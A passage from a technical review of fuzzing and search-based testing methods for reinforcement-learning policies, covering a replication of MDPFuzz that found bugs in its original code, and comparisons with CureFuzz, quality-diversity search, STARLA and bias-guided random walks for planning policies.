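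Pang and colleagues tested freshness by comparing MDPFuzz with a version without it, which keeps a mutant only if its reward is lower than its parent's. Both started from the same corpus. MDPFuzz found clearly more crashes on every policy. In ACAS Xu the two were close for the first four hours. After that, the version without freshness found hardly any more crashes and soon stopped because it ran out of seeds, while MDPFuzz found another 37 in the remaining eight hours.

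The published algorithm adds seeds to the corpus and never removes them, so a fuzzer should not have run out of seeds here. The program that produced these results must have worked differently. If it discarded seeds after using them, freshness may have helped mainly by adding more mutants to the corpus, which kept it from emptying. A rule that accepted some mutants at random might then have had the same effect.

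Pang and colleagues also plotted the mixtures for the reinforcement-learning driver with and without freshness, and the mixture with freshness covered a larger area. This is close to automatic, because a search that collects runs for being unusual under a mixture will end up with a wider mixture, whether or not the new runs are more dangerous.

### Faults in the original code

Mazouni, Gotlieb and two colleagues tried to repeat these experiments with the published code and found that the code differed from the published algorithm in ways that affected the results.

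Two of the differences were deliberate. The code replaces each ratio Pr(Sₜ, Sₜ₊₁)/Pr(Sₜ) with 1 if it is larger than 1. Mazouni and colleagues think this was meant to simplify the calculation by treating densities like probabilities. But densities, unlike probabilities, can exceed 1, so the change makes a big difference. Suppose the first state of a run has a density of 1, and the run has 50 ratios of 2 and 49 ratios of 0.5. The product is 2, far above the threshold of 0.01. With the large ratios cut to 1, the product is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, and the run counts as fresh. With the same starting density, seven ratios of 0.5 are enough to bring any run below the threshold, however ordinary the rest of it is.

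The other deliberate change is in how the code updates the mixtures. The algorithm feeds every state of a new run to DynEM, but the code uses only the first state for the single-state mixture and only 10% of the states for the pair mixture. When Mazouni and colleagues asked about this, Pang and colleagues replied that it was a good compromise between speed and accuracy, and that the mixtures were not powerful enough to estimate long sequences.

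Together, the two changes may alter what the code measures. In CARLA every run starts with the car at rest, so a mixture that learns only from first states will give moving cars a very low density. That density is the denominator of the ratio, so many ratios later in the run would be huge, and the code would cut them to 1. The result would depend largely on how unusual the starting state was, and much less on the drive that followed.

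Other differences were plain mistakes:

- In Coop Navi, the code stored a reference to each initial state instead of a copy. As the agents moved, the stored state moved with them, so the corpus filled up with final states in which the agents had already collided or finished. Mutating such a state tends to give a very short run.
- Also in Coop Navi, the code computed the slightly changed state for the sensitivity test but never started a run from it.
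- In BipedalWalker, someone had disabled the lines that make sure a mutant differs from its seed. About 20% of the mutations changed nothing.

The version without freshness, which Pang and colleagues had used for their main comparison, was missing for every task except BipedalWalker. The BipedalWalker version still computed the densities but ignored them, so it took all the computing time that freshness requires. Pang and colleagues suggested recreating the missing versions by changing the condition for keeping a mutant, but this would leave the unused density computation in place. Mazouni and colleagues suspect that the version in the original comparison computed unused densities too. The plots of the two mixtures support this suspicion, because Pang and colleagues could draw a mixture for the version without freshness only if at least some of its runs computed one.

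The code's settings also differed from the paper's. The code used γ = 0.1 for CARLA instead of 0.01, and K = 1 for Coop Navi, which reduces the mixture to a single bell curve. It also sampled a fixed number of initial states instead of sampling for two hours. Pang and colleagues confirmed the paper's settings and explained that they had changed the parameters later for testing and debugging. Pang (2022) archived a version of the code, *Qi-Pang/MDPFuzz*, on 30 April 2022, a little under three months before the conference, so readers should be able to check at least some of the later changes.

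### Running the original code again

Mazouni and colleagues restored the confirmed settings, wrote the missing versions that don't use freshness, and ran the code both with and without the bugs. They ran each campaign three times, for 12 hours each time, except in CARLA, where runs are slow and they allowed 24 hours.

The version without freshness now found more crashes in ACAS Xu, BipedalWalker and the corrected Coop Navi. CARLA was the only environment where freshness still helped. Repairing the mutation in BipedalWalker did not change its result.

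In Coop Navi, the version with freshness outperformed the one without it when at least one of the two bugs remained, as it had in 2022, but did worse once both were fixed. Mazouni and colleagues conclude that the bugs were already present in the original experiments. The corrected program also completed fewer than half as many tests, because it no longer started runs from states in which the task was already over.

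Mazouni and colleagues could not run every combination. A fourth Coop Navi variant, meant to isolate the sensitivity bug, ended in fatal errors. When every seed has a sensitivity of zero, the rule for choosing a seed computes 0/0, which the code doesn't handle. The driving results are also less complete than the originals, because Pang and colleagues tested two CARLA policies, while Mazouni and colleagues report a single CARLA task without identifying the policy.

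Much of the difference came from computing time. In the tasks other than CARLA, the version without freshness needed less than 6 hours to run as many tests as the full version ran in 12. In CARLA, it needed 16 hours to match 24. The saving in CARLA is surprisingly large, since computing a density takes only 0.25 seconds by Pang and colleagues' measurements and a CARLA test takes about 12 seconds. Mazouni and colleagues used different hardware, which may be part of the reason. Another likely cause is that freshness lets more mutants into the corpus, and MDPFuzz has to run the policy again for each of them to measure its sensitivity.

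### Seven tasks and a random baseline

Mazouni and colleagues then wrote both fuzzers again from scratch, following the published algorithm without the clipped ratios or the partial updates. They added random testing and three new tasks:

- Cart Pole: a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. The run fails if the pole tips too far or the cart leaves its range.
- Lunar Lander: a spacecraft has to land on a pad. The tests vary only the force that acts on it at the start, and the run fails if it crashes or flies out of view.
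- Taxi: a taxi on an 18 × 13 grid collects a passenger and takes them to a destination. A collision or an invalid action, such as dropping off a passenger who isn't in the car, counts as a failure.

Each method ran 5,000 tests per campaign, and the fuzzers used some of these to sample their first 1,000 seeds. Because the limit was on tests instead of hours, the version without freshness gained no advantage from being faster. Each task had five campaigns, except CARLA, which had three. In Lunar Lander and BipedalWalker, Mazouni and colleagues fixed the simulator's random choices so that the same initial state always gave the same run, but CARLA's traffic could still vary.

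It still did at least as well in every task:

| Task | Original code, equal time | New code, equal number of tests | Fuzzers against random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Better without freshness | 175% more failures without freshness | More failures |
| CARLA | Better with freshness | 33% more failures without freshness | More failures |
| BipedalWalker | Better without freshness | No clear difference | More failures |
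| Coop Navi | Better without freshness, once corrected | No clear difference | More failures |
| Cart Pole | Not in the original study | No clear difference | More failures |
| Taxi | Not in the original study | No clear difference | More failures |
| Lunar Lander | Not in the original study | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Both percentages are uncertain, because the ACAS Xu results without freshness varied widely between campaigns and the CARLA figure comes from only three campaigns. For the other tasks, Mazouni and colleagues plot the number of failures over time but don't give totals.

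The two studies' findings on freshness differ only for CARLA. The original code had clipped ratios and partial updates, which the new code lacked. The original's cruder measure may have worked better for driving, perhaps because it mostly rewarded unusual starting scenes. With only three campaigns on each side, chance is also a reasonable explanation.

In every task except CARLA, computing the densities more than doubled the full version's total running time. A tester with a fixed number of hours would therefore see a larger gap than the table shows.

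#### The tie in Lunar Lander

Mazouni and colleagues ran the Lunar Lander policy from four million evenly spaced starting forces to find out why fuzzing hadn't helped there. They expected the failures to be scattered evenly, which would have given a fuzzer no pattern to follow. Instead the failures were concentrated in certain regions, so a good search should have beaten random testing. They take this as a sign that small mutations are a limited way to explore the possible starts.

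The tie is weak evidence, though, because the policy fails from only about 0.5% of starts. At that rate, 5,000 random tests find about 25 failures, give or take five. A fuzzer that was 20% better would find about 30, and five campaigns could easily fail to show that difference.

#### Different crashes or more of the same

A fuzzer could beat random testing just by finding the same weakness repeatedly. To check for this, Mazouni and colleagues projected all the failures onto two dimensions. In BipedalWalker, Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Taxi, the failures from all three methods were mixed. In CARLA and Coop Navi, the failures from random testing were spread widely, while those from the fuzzers were concentrated in clusters that random testing covered less. In ACAS Xu, each method found mostly failures that the others did not.

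For CARLA, this suggests that fuzzing and random testing complement each other, since the fuzzer can find more failures overall and still miss some that random testing would find. This evidence is rough, however, because the CARLA input has 406 numbers, and distances in a two-dimensional projection of them can mislead.

### Why freshness may fail to help

Mazouni and colleagues also checked whether badly chosen settings were to blame. They tried thresholds of 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0, and then 20 combinations of K and γ, with K between 6 and 14. The threshold made little difference, and no combination was best overall. Smaller values of K and γ sometimes did slightly better, depending on the task.

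The replication found that most densities were either close to zero or close to infinity. This is likely because the formula multiplies 99 ratios together for a run of 100 states. If the geometric mean of the ratios is 0.5, their product is about 10⁻³⁰, and if it is 2, the product is nearly 10³⁰. Ignoring the first factor, the product falls below a threshold of 0.01 when the mean ratio is under 0.955, and below a threshold of 1.0 when the mean is under 1. Raising the threshold a hundredfold shifts the cut-off for the mean ratio by less than 5%.

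The threshold doesn't have a fixed meaning either, because a density depends on the units. Suppose a tester records one of the car's coordinates in centimetres instead of metres. The density of the first state and each of the 99 ratios fall by a factor of 100, so the density of the whole run falls by a factor of 10²⁰⁰. A familiar run could then count as fresh even though the car drove exactly the same way. The values that the formula produces are therefore usually much less tidy than those in the illustration, where a density rises from 0.008 to 0.048.

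The mixtures also lose information about earlier runs quickly. At γ = 0.01, each update reduces the weight of all earlier states by 1%, and the published algorithm makes an update for every state in a run. After a run of 100 states, that run holds 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, of the mixture's total weight. For the 300 steps of BipedalWalker, the share is 95%. If one of ten equally weighted components absorbs a whole CARLA run, that run makes up about 95% of what the component then represents. Ten components that change this fast can't keep a useful record of hundreds of earlier runs, so the search may return to states it covered an hour earlier and count them as new.

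The parameter study doesn't rule this out, because all 20 combinations used values of γ above 0.01, which make earlier states lose weight in the mixtures even faster. With γ = 0.0001, a run of 100 states would get about 1% of the weight. Such a value would be worth testing before abandoning density as a guide.

The published pseudocode may have another flaw. Standard expectation-maximization divides the weights w by their sum so that every new state has the same total influence, but the pseudocode omits this division. A program that copied it literally would give almost no weight to states far from all the components, which are the most novel ones. In Pang and colleagues' illustration, the density does rise after the update, so the division may be missing only from the printed version.

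Even a perfect measure of freshness might not produce more crashes, because most new behaviour is harmless. A policy that turns into an empty side street for the first time, for example, is doing something new but safe. Keeping that mutant requires an extra run to measure its sensitivity and leaves fewer tests for more dangerous seeds. Ordinary fuzzers also spend tests this way, but new code is often their only way to reach a bug deeper in the program. In driving, the search can already use the reward to judge something about how badly a run went. Freshness should help most where the reward gives no warning, for example if a policy earns full reward until a second before the collision.

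### What remains of the method

Mazouni and colleagues recommend dropping the mixtures and keeping the simpler fuzzer, which found more failures than random testing in six of the seven tasks. The simpler fuzzer retains mutation, the choice of seeds by sensitivity, and the rule that a mutant must earn less reward than its parent. They limit this advice to MDPFuzz's measure of freshness and say that a general conclusion about guiding a fuzzer by coverage would require more research.

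Neither study tests the remaining parts separately. A tester could find out whether sensitivity is worth measuring by running the simpler fuzzer with seeds chosen uniformly at random. Each sensitivity measurement takes a full run of the policy. If half of all mutants earn less reward than their parents, the fuzzer makes three runs for every two tests, and in CARLA a third of the simulation time goes to measuring sensitivity. Random testing could use that time for more tests. Mazouni and colleagues counted the runs made while sampling the first seeds toward the fuzzers' totals, but they don't state whether they also counted the later sensitivity runs. If they didn't, the fuzzers' lead over random testing is smaller than it appears.

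Their new package, *Replicate of MDPFuzz*, makes such experiments easier. It offers fuzzing with the mixtures, fuzzing without them and random testing in a single program. To test another policy, a user writes one class that creates and mutates initial states, loads the policy and runs it. The included example runs MDPFuzz and random testing on MountainCar for 2,500 tests each.

The *ICSE-2024 Replication Package for CUREFUZZ*, soarsmu's code for a later fuzzer, builds on Pang's original MDPFuzz repository and contains all five original policies, including Coop Navi. Anyone who uses that code as a baseline should first check that its seeds are still initial states, because otherwise a new fuzzer could appear to beat MDPFuzz only because of a bug in the baseline.

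## Other signals for guiding the search

MDPFuzz's density estimate did little to improve its search. A better measure of novelty might help, or a different signal, such as a prediction of which runs will fail. Researchers have tried both, but only some have tested them on driving policies.

### Novelty as a prediction error

CureFuzz keeps MDPFuzz's loop but replaces the mixtures of bell curves with two small neural networks. He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, first presented it at a software-engineering conference in 2024. Both networks take a state and return a few numbers. One, the target network T, has random weights that never change, so its outputs mean nothing in themselves. The other, the predictor P, learns to reproduce those outputs. The novelty of a state s is the predictor's squared error:

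E(s) = ‖T(s) − P(s)‖².

Suppose the target returns 0.7 for a car waiting at a red light. An untrained predictor might return 0.1, a squared error of 0.36. After training on a few hundred similar states, the predictor returns 0.68, and the squared error is 0.0004. When the car enters a roundabout for the first time, the error is large again.

The algorithm predicts the target's output only for states that have already occurred, although the paper's introduction describes it as predicting what happens next in a run. This is an advantage in random traffic because the target's output for a given state never varies, so the predictor can learn it. A network that had to predict which way an oncoming car will turn would keep making errors however often it was trained on the junction, so the junction would always look novel.

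CureFuzz scores a run by the predictor's mean error over its states and trains the predictor a little after each run. The mean stays in a much more usable range than MDPFuzz's product of 99 ratios, which usually came out close to zero or infinity. However, it dilutes short events, because one strange second in a ten-second drive gets only a tenth of the weight.

The score affects the search in two places. CureFuzz keeps a mutant that did not crash if its novelty exceeds a threshold or its reward is lower than its parent's. It then picks seeds with probability proportional to

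e^(−αr) + e^(βi) + γr′,

where r is the run's total reward, i its novelty, and α, β and γ are settings. The last quantity, r′, is the distance between the end state of the run and the end state of a second run from a slightly changed start. Like MDPFuzz's sensitivity, it takes an extra run of the policy. It can also be large for a harmless reason, for instance if the car turned left in one run and right in the other.

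The balance between the terms depends heavily on the settings. Novelty is never negative, so its term is at least 1, while the reward term lies between 0 and 1 whenever the reward is positive. With α = 0.05 and β = 1, a tester would in effect be searching for novelty alone, because a drop in reward from 80 to 60 adds only 0.03 to a seed's score, while a rise in novelty from 0.1 to 0.5 adds 0.54.

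#### What He and colleagues found

He and colleagues tested the same five policies as Pang and colleagues, for 12 hours each and five times over. They compared CureFuzz with MDPFuzz, with a version of CureFuzz that lacks the novelty score, and with a method by Li and colleagues that generates test states with a diffusion model. These are the average numbers of crashes:

| Policy | MDPFuzz | Diffusion method | CureFuzz | CureFuzz without novelty |
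|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 120 | 158 | 295 | 46 |
| CARLA, imitation learning | 86 | 113 | 181 | 53 |
| ACAS Xu | 183 | 138 | 268 | 46 |
| Coop Navi | 52 | 185 | 85 | 29 |
| BipedalWalker | 126 | 281 | 658 | 367 |

Computing the novelty score takes very little time. For the reinforcement-learning driver, CureFuzz spent 0.008 seconds per iteration choosing and assessing tests, while MDPFuzz spent 0.855 seconds. Speed can't explain CureFuzz's lead in CARLA, where it found 146% more crashes. A test there took about 12 seconds in Pang and colleagues' campaigns, so saving 0.85 seconds allows roughly 8% more tests. In Coop Navi, where tests are quick, the same calculation gives about 50% more tests, so speed may account for most of CureFuzz's 62% lead.

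The last column is harder to explain. CureFuzz without novelty is guided by reward and by sensitivity to small changes, much like the simplified MDPFuzz that Mazouni and Gotlieb found to beat the full version in most cases. Yet CureFuzz without novelty did worse than the full MDPFuzz on every policy except BipedalWalker, and in ACAS Xu it found a quarter as many crashes. This may be because it measures sensitivity by end states, which possibly works worse than measuring it by reward. It may also have run out of seeds, as Pang and colleagues' version without freshness did, in which case the novelty score helped partly by keeping the corpus full.

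There was also no random baseline. Kang and colleagues, who later included one, found slightly fewer CARLA crashes with CureFuzz than with random testing.

#### Counting distinct crashes

To check whether the crashes differed from each other, He and colleagues divided the state space into a grid by cutting the range of each state variable into 5, 10 or 100 equal bins, then counted the cells that contain a crash. For the reinforcement-learning driver with 5 bins per variable, the crashes from CureFuzz filled 10 cells and those from MDPFuzz filled 9, a lead of 11% for CureFuzz. With 100 bins, the counts were 89 and 30, a lead of about 200%. The size of CureFuzz's lead therefore depends on the number of bins the tester chooses.

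The grid also seems to leave out most of the traffic. CureFuzz covered 8% of the cells with 5 bins per variable. Around 3,600 runs of 100 states can visit at most 360,000 cells, so the grid has at most 4.5 million cells and nine variables. The 100 vehicles in the scene have 300 variables. Two crashes could therefore count as the same one even if the cars around the ego vehicle were in quite different places.

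### Stopping familiar runs early

CureFuzz and MDPFuzz evaluate a run only after it has finished. SeqDivFuzz, a fuzzer by Wang and colleagues, tries to save simulation time by detecting familiar runs while the policy is still driving. According to Kang and colleagues, it uses a Siamese network to compare the states so far with a sample of stored "golden" sequences. This type of network applies the same weights to two inputs and measures the distance between the outputs, so it can learn what makes two drives alike. If a voting rule classifies the run as too similar to the stored sequences, SeqDivFuzz stops it and starts another test.

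Whether early stopping finds more crashes in the same time depends on which runs it stops. Suppose it cuts off half of all runs after a quarter of their length. The average run then takes 62.5% of the full time, so the tester completes 1.6 times as many. If the stopped runs are as likely to crash as the others, half of the crashes are lost, and the total falls to 0.8 times what it was. To find at least as many crashes as before, the stopped half must contain no more than 37.5% of them. This calculation ignores the time the comparisons take.

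Drives that end in a collision often begin like many others. In the run where Pang and colleagues' car hit a fence, the first two seconds would look like any other car pulling away from the kerb. The method suits testers who already have many crashes and want new kinds, and whose simulator is slow enough that saving a few seconds matters.

### Generating starts instead of mutating them

Li and colleagues' 2023 method samples each new test from a diffusion model instead of mutating seeds. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise, in many small steps, into something that resembles its training examples. According to Kang and colleagues, the method first trains the model on normal test inputs, then fine-tunes it with a reward for runs whose end states differ from earlier ones. Over time, the model generates more starting states that lead to unfamiliar end states.

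Mutation has the weakness that it moves every car independently. A generative model can in principle avoid this by learning which positions occur together, but it can learn only from its examples. If a simulator placed the cars in the training scenes at random, the model will learn to place them at random too.

He et al. object that the method considers only how a run ends. It treats a drive that has a near miss but arrives normally like any other arrival, so the model gets no reward for a start from which a slight change might cause a crash. They also left the method out of their timing comparison because it retrains its model in every iteration, which can take much longer than a fuzzer's bookkeeping.

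It nevertheless found more crashes than MDPFuzz on four of the five policies tested. For the reinforcement-learning driver, its crashes were less varied than MDPFuzz's. Its 158 crashes filled 21 cells of the finest grid, while MDPFuzz's 120 filled 30. In Coop Navi, it found more than twice as many crashes as CureFuzz, with many agents near the edge of the permitted area. Those crashes filled more cells than CureFuzz's at every grid size, although in a plot they look like one weakness found repeatedly.

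### One test for each kind of behaviour

A fuzzer that tries to maximise the number of crashes gains as much from the fiftieth collision with the same fence as from a new kind of failure. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to avoid this with quality-diversity search, a type of evolutionary algorithm that roboticists use to collect many different solutions to one task. Their main version uses an algorithm called MAP-Elites:

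1. The tester chooses two numbers that describe how the policy behaved during a run, and divides the range of each into 50 intervals. This gives a grid of 2,500 cells.
2. The program runs the policy from 1,000 random starts and puts each test in the cell that matches its behaviour.
3. It picks a stored test, mutates the start and runs the policy again.
4. It works out the two numbers for the new run. If the cell is empty, the test goes in. If the cell is full, the test with the lower total reward stays and the other one goes.
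5. It returns to step 3 until it has used 5,000 tests.

For a car, the two numbers might be its top speed and its smallest gap to another vehicle. A test with a reward of 75 enters an empty cell even if the grid holds hundreds of tests with lower rewards, because it is compared only with runs in which the car behaved similarly. MDPFuzz instead compares a mutant's reward with its parent's. Placing a test in the grid after a run takes hardly any time.

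People have to design the grid, and they need to know the task to do it well. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues took the descriptions for two of their three tasks from earlier work:

| Task | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | Horizontal position when the craft first touches the ground | Vertical speed at that moment |
| BipedalWalker | Position relative to the goal, averaged over the run | Angle of the body, averaged over the run |
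| Taxi | Actions taken to pick up the passenger | Actions taken to deliver the passenger |

They also tried Novelty Search, which ignores the reward and looks only for behaviour far from what it has already seen. Every method had 5,000 tests and ten repetitions, and the simulators were deterministic. The table shows the number of different failing starts compared with random testing:

| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty Search | MDPFuzz |
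|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | Up to 206% more | Up to 152% more | About the same |
| BipedalWalker | 30% more | 56% more | 17% more |
| Taxi | Up to 12% more | 23% fewer | 27% fewer |

The Lunar Lander result is the most informative. Mazouni and Gotlieb's replication of MDPFuzz found no clear gain over random testing on Lunar Lander, although the failures lay close together. At the replication's failure rate, random testing finds about 25 failures in 5,000 tests and MAP-Elites about 75, far too large a difference to be chance. One likely reason is that MAP-Elites keeps failing tests in its grid and mutates them further, while MDPFuzz never mutates a crash. Where failures cluster, starts near a failing one often fail too.

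That would also make many of the extra failures near-copies. The number of failing behaviours, meaning cells with at least one failure, rose by 189% in Lunar Lander, slightly less than the number of failures did. In the other two tasks it did not differ significantly from random testing, even though MAP-Elites found more failures. Each failure was therefore no more likely to show a new behaviour. The end states of the failed landings were up to 30% closer together than with random testing. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the craft touched down in various places and then hit the same edge of the terrain.

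The quality-diversity study's result for MDPFuzz on Taxi contradicts the replication, in which MDPFuzz beat random testing. The difference may arise because the quality-diversity study counts only distinct failing starts. A mutation in Taxi moves one coordinate by one square, so a fuzzer can easily repeat a start it has already tried.

#### Choosing a grid for driving

On BipedalWalker, MAP-Elites found 11.5% to 30% more failures than random testing with all four pairs of numbers used to describe a run. Novelty Search ranged from about 20% fewer failures to 90% more. The reward guides MAP-Elites towards bad runs even when the description is poor, so it is the better choice for a tester who isn't sure what to measure.

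A 50 by 50 grid would be too large for testing a driving policy, because random testing completes only about 2,400 CARLA runs in 12 hours, fewer than the grid has cells. Most tests would land in empty cells, with no earlier test to compare them against. Dividing each number into ten intervals would give 100 cells and about 24 tests per cell. But if the two numbers were top speed and smallest gap, running into the back of a van and hitting a cyclist at a junction could share a cell. The tester would also have to log crashes separately, since a run in which the car gets stuck can earn less reward than a run that ends in a crash, and so replace the crash in the grid.

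A later journal article, *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing* by Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues, removes some of this design work. It uses repeated runs with random outcomes to define a general-purpose description of behaviour that needs no knowledge of the task. The article reports more varied failures without a significant loss in their number, a more modest claim than the gains reported in 2024. In CARLA, running each start five times would mean that 2,400 runs test only 480 starts. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2026) also looks for varied failures, applying multi-objective testing to deep reinforcement-learning agents.

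### Predicting which runs will fail

If a program could predict from a description of a run that it would crash, the tester could save simulation time for the promising cases. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif et al., 2022) introduces STARLA, a method designed to do this. STARLA searches over whole runs instead of starting states. Each candidate is a list of states with the action taken in each, and a genetic algorithm cuts, joins and alters these lists.

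#### Grouping states by the policy's own estimates

Two runs almost never contain exactly the same state, so STARLA first groups similar states. It tests deep Q-networks, which estimate Q(s, a), the total reward expected after taking action a in state s. Two states belong to the same group if, for every action, Q(s, a)/d rounds up to the same whole number, where d is a setting. With d = 1, a state with values of 12.3 and 9.8 for its two actions falls into the same group as one with 12.9 and 9.1, because both pairs of values round up to 13 and 10.

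A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, then learns to predict failure from the groups that occur in a run, ignoring their order. For Cart Pole, Zolfagharian and colleagues trained and tested it on 2,111 runs, 733 of which were failures, and tried ten values of d. At d = 0.005 there were 195,073 groups, and the forest was right 63% of the time, slightly worse than always answering "no failure". At d = 1 there were 1,035 groups, and it was right 97% of the time. At d = 100 there were only four groups, and accuracy fell to 77%. Very small groups rarely recur from one run to the next, and very large ones mix safe states with dangerous ones.

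#### The genetic search

STARLA begins with random runs of the policy, 1,500 of them for Cart Pole. For up to ten generations it favours runs that score low on three measures:

- the total reward;
- 1 minus the forest's predicted probability of failure;
- the policy's certainty, which is the average gap between the probabilities of its first and second choice of action.

Low certainty indicates that a small change could switch the policy to a different action. The measures are meant to complement each other. For example, a car that drives much too fast may receive a high reward until it hits something, but the forest can still detect the danger.

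STARLA creates new candidates in two ways. In a crossover, it finds two runs that pass through the same group of states, cuts both there and swaps their endings. The result needs no simulation because the forest can evaluate it. In a mutation, STARLA slightly changes one state, such as the angle of the pole, and runs the policy from there. For a policy that drives using a camera, Zolfagharian and colleagues suggest changing the brightness or adding specks of dust to the lens.

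A run with a swapped ending may be one the policy would never produce, so STARLA replays the best candidates at the end. If the policy chooses a different action from the one listed in the candidate, STARLA gives it the listed state instead of the real one, and discards the candidate if the policy still chooses a different action. Zolfagharian and colleagues defend the substitution by comparing the real and listed states, whose cosine distance was below 0.25 in at least 94% of these cases. Cosine distance is a weak check because it compares only the proportions of the numbers. A car 10 m from an obstacle at 5 m/s and one 20 m away at 10 m/s have a cosine distance of zero, yet at equal braking the faster car needs four times the braking distance.

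#### What STARLA found

The experiments covered Cart Pole and a version of MountainCar in which leaving the track on the left counts as a failure. In Cart Pole only leaving the track counted, and a fallen pole did not. Each method executed the same number of runs. The first row for each task leaves out STARLA's initial random runs, as if the tester had them already, and the second row includes them:

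| Task | Runs | STARLA's failures | Random testing's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole, first runs free | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 |
| Cart Pole, all runs counted | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 |
| MountainCar, first runs free | 2,948 | 466 | 390 |
| MountainCar, all runs counted | 4,448 | 657 | 591 |

With all runs counted, STARLA's advantage was 25% in Cart Pole and 11% in MountainCar. The policies were very weak, failing in a third of random runs in Cart Pole and 13% in MountainCar. Zolfagharian and colleagues expect far fewer failures in real agents. A driving policy that crashes in 0.3% of random runs would produce four or five failures in 1,500 runs, too few to train the forest. STARLA also uses runs from training, when the policy still failed often, but those runs show the mistakes of a partly trained policy.

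The forest's accuracy did not carry over to the search. In MountainCar it classified 99% of held-out cases correctly, but only 466 of the roughly 2,950 runs that STARLA executed were failures. This is partly because STARLA also keeps runs for low reward or low certainty alone. Swapped endings probably account for much of the remaining gap, because the forest was trained on runs that had happened and then applied to runs that had not.

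Zolfagharian et al. say STARLA needs the training data but no access to the policy's internals. He et al. disagree, and left STARLA out of their comparison partly for that reason. STARLA does need the network's value for every action to group the states, and a tester who sees only steering and braking doesn't have those values. It also needs a finite list of actions, so steering would have to be divided into fixed steps. The search itself took 65 to 89 minutes on average.

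### The shape of a run

In planning tasks, the path the policy takes can also guide the search. The random-walk fuzzer of Eisenhut and colleagues chooses each step using a bias, a number for each possible next state. If two states have biases of 6 and 2, the walk moves to the first with a probability of 75%. The older bias was the cost of the policy's run from that state. This cost can be high because the policy takes an indirect path, but also because the goal is far away.

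Eisenhut and colleagues therefore proposed three biases that compare parts of the run with an estimate of the distance between states. Let the policy pass through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. Let c(sᵢ, sⱼ) be what it spends between two of them, h(sᵢ, sⱼ) the estimated cost of the cheapest way from one to the other, and h(sᵢ) the estimated cost of reaching the goal. Each bias takes the largest value over all pairs with i < j:

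- Near-loop: c(sᵢ, sⱼ) − h(sⱼ, sᵢ). It is high if the policy spent a lot to get from sᵢ to sⱼ but could return cheaply, so the run has almost closed a circle.
- Detour: c(sᵢ, sⱼ) − h(sᵢ, sⱼ). It is high if there seems to be a much cheaper way between the same two states.
- Surface: c(sᵢ, sⱼ) − (h(sᵢ) − h(sⱼ)). It is high if the policy spent a lot without getting closer to the goal.

Take a square block with junctions A, B, C and D, one minute apart, and a destination one minute beyond D. The policy drives from A through B and C to D and on to the destination, which takes four minutes. If the streets are two-way, it could have gone straight from A to D and arrived in two. If they are one-way in the order A, B, C, D and back to A, its route is the only sensible one. With exact distances, the biases come out as follows:

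| Bias | Two-way streets | One-way streets |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the run | 4 | 4 |
| Near-loop | 2 | 2 |
| Detour | 2 | 0 |
| Surface | 2 | 0 |

The cost of the run doesn't separate the two cases. The near-loop bias doesn't either, because on the one-way streets the car is also only one minute from its starting point when it passes D. Only the detour and surface biases show that a better route existed.

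#### Why a positive detour value proves a bug

Here, h* is the exact distance. If the starting state is solvable and the detour value is positive, then c(sᵢ, sⱼ) > h*(sᵢ, sⱼ) for some pair, and the starting state is a bug. If the policy reaches the goal, replacing its path from sᵢ to sⱼ with the lower-cost one gives a complete plan that costs less than the policy's run, so the run was not optimal. If the policy never reaches the goal, its cost is infinite, while a solvable state has a plan of finite cost.

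With exact distances, the program doesn't have to check every pair of states, because the whole run always gives the largest difference, c(s₀, sₙ) − h*(s₀, sₙ). Extending a stretch of the run by one action of cost k adds k to the policy's cost and at most k to the shortest distance, so the difference never shrinks.

The paper also states the reverse, that every bug from which the policy does reach the goal has a positive detour value. This fails if there is more than one way to satisfy the goal. Suppose a car has to reach any free parking space, and the policy takes the shortest route to a distant one although a closer one is free. The state is a bug, but its detour value is zero because there was no shorter route to the space the policy chose. The surface bias detects this case because it measures the distance to the nearest goal.

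Exact distances usually take too much computation, so the fuzzer uses a quick estimate that ignores the facts an action makes false. In a driving task, a car that had moved from A to B would count as being in both places. Because the distance is an estimate, a positive value is only a hint that the policy has done badly, and a separate test oracle has to confirm the bug.

#### Where the biases helped

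Eisenhut and colleagues tested two kinds of neural policy, called ASNets and graph neural networks. They gave the fuzzer an hour per planning problem to generate test states, and the oracle two hours to check them. With the quick estimates, at least one of the new biases beat both the cost bias and an unbiased walk in 8 of 12 task families for ASNets and 4 of 6 for graph networks. These are some of the results, as the percentage of test states that the oracle confirmed as bugs:

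| Task (policy) | No bias | Cost | Detour | Surface | Near-loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga: unloading aircraft parts (ASNets) | 35.9 | 41.7 | 51.8 | 44.4 | 41.1 |
| Woodworking (ASNets) | 55.6 | 78.2 | 81.1 | 88.5 | 75.9 |
| Delivery (graph network) | 18.2 | 17.5 | 21.6 | 17.3 | 23.3 |
| Blocks (ASNets) | 7.6 | 7.2 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| Visitall (graph network) | 41.3 | 59.4 | 51.9 | 51.1 | 58.6 |
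| Floortile (ASNets) | 11.3 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

No bias was best everywhere, and the gain over the plain cost bias was often small. In Floortile, where robots paint floor tiles, every bias was worse than none. Robots there can get stuck behind tiles they have painted, which makes the task impossible to finish. The biases favour these unsolvable states because the policy does badly in them, but they are never bugs because no policy could succeed from them.

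Another experiment, which used exact distances, fits this explanation. It covered fewer states because many exact calculations took too long. In Floortile, 31.4% of states were confirmed as bugs when the surface bias used exact distances, compared with 3.9% when it used the estimate and 8.5% with no bias. The surface bias is the only one of the three that rules out a state when the goal is unreachable, and with exact distances it never misses such a state. The detour and near-loop biases stayed at 3.9% even with exact distances. In MBlocks, another task, exact distances raised the surface bias's rate of confirmed bugs from 13.5% to 66.4%.

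Eisenhut and colleagues doubt that further biases would help much, because even exact distances generally did not make much difference. Floortile and MBlocks are exceptions, and they suggest that the fuzzer had more to gain from knowing which states are solvable than from a finer measure of bad driving.

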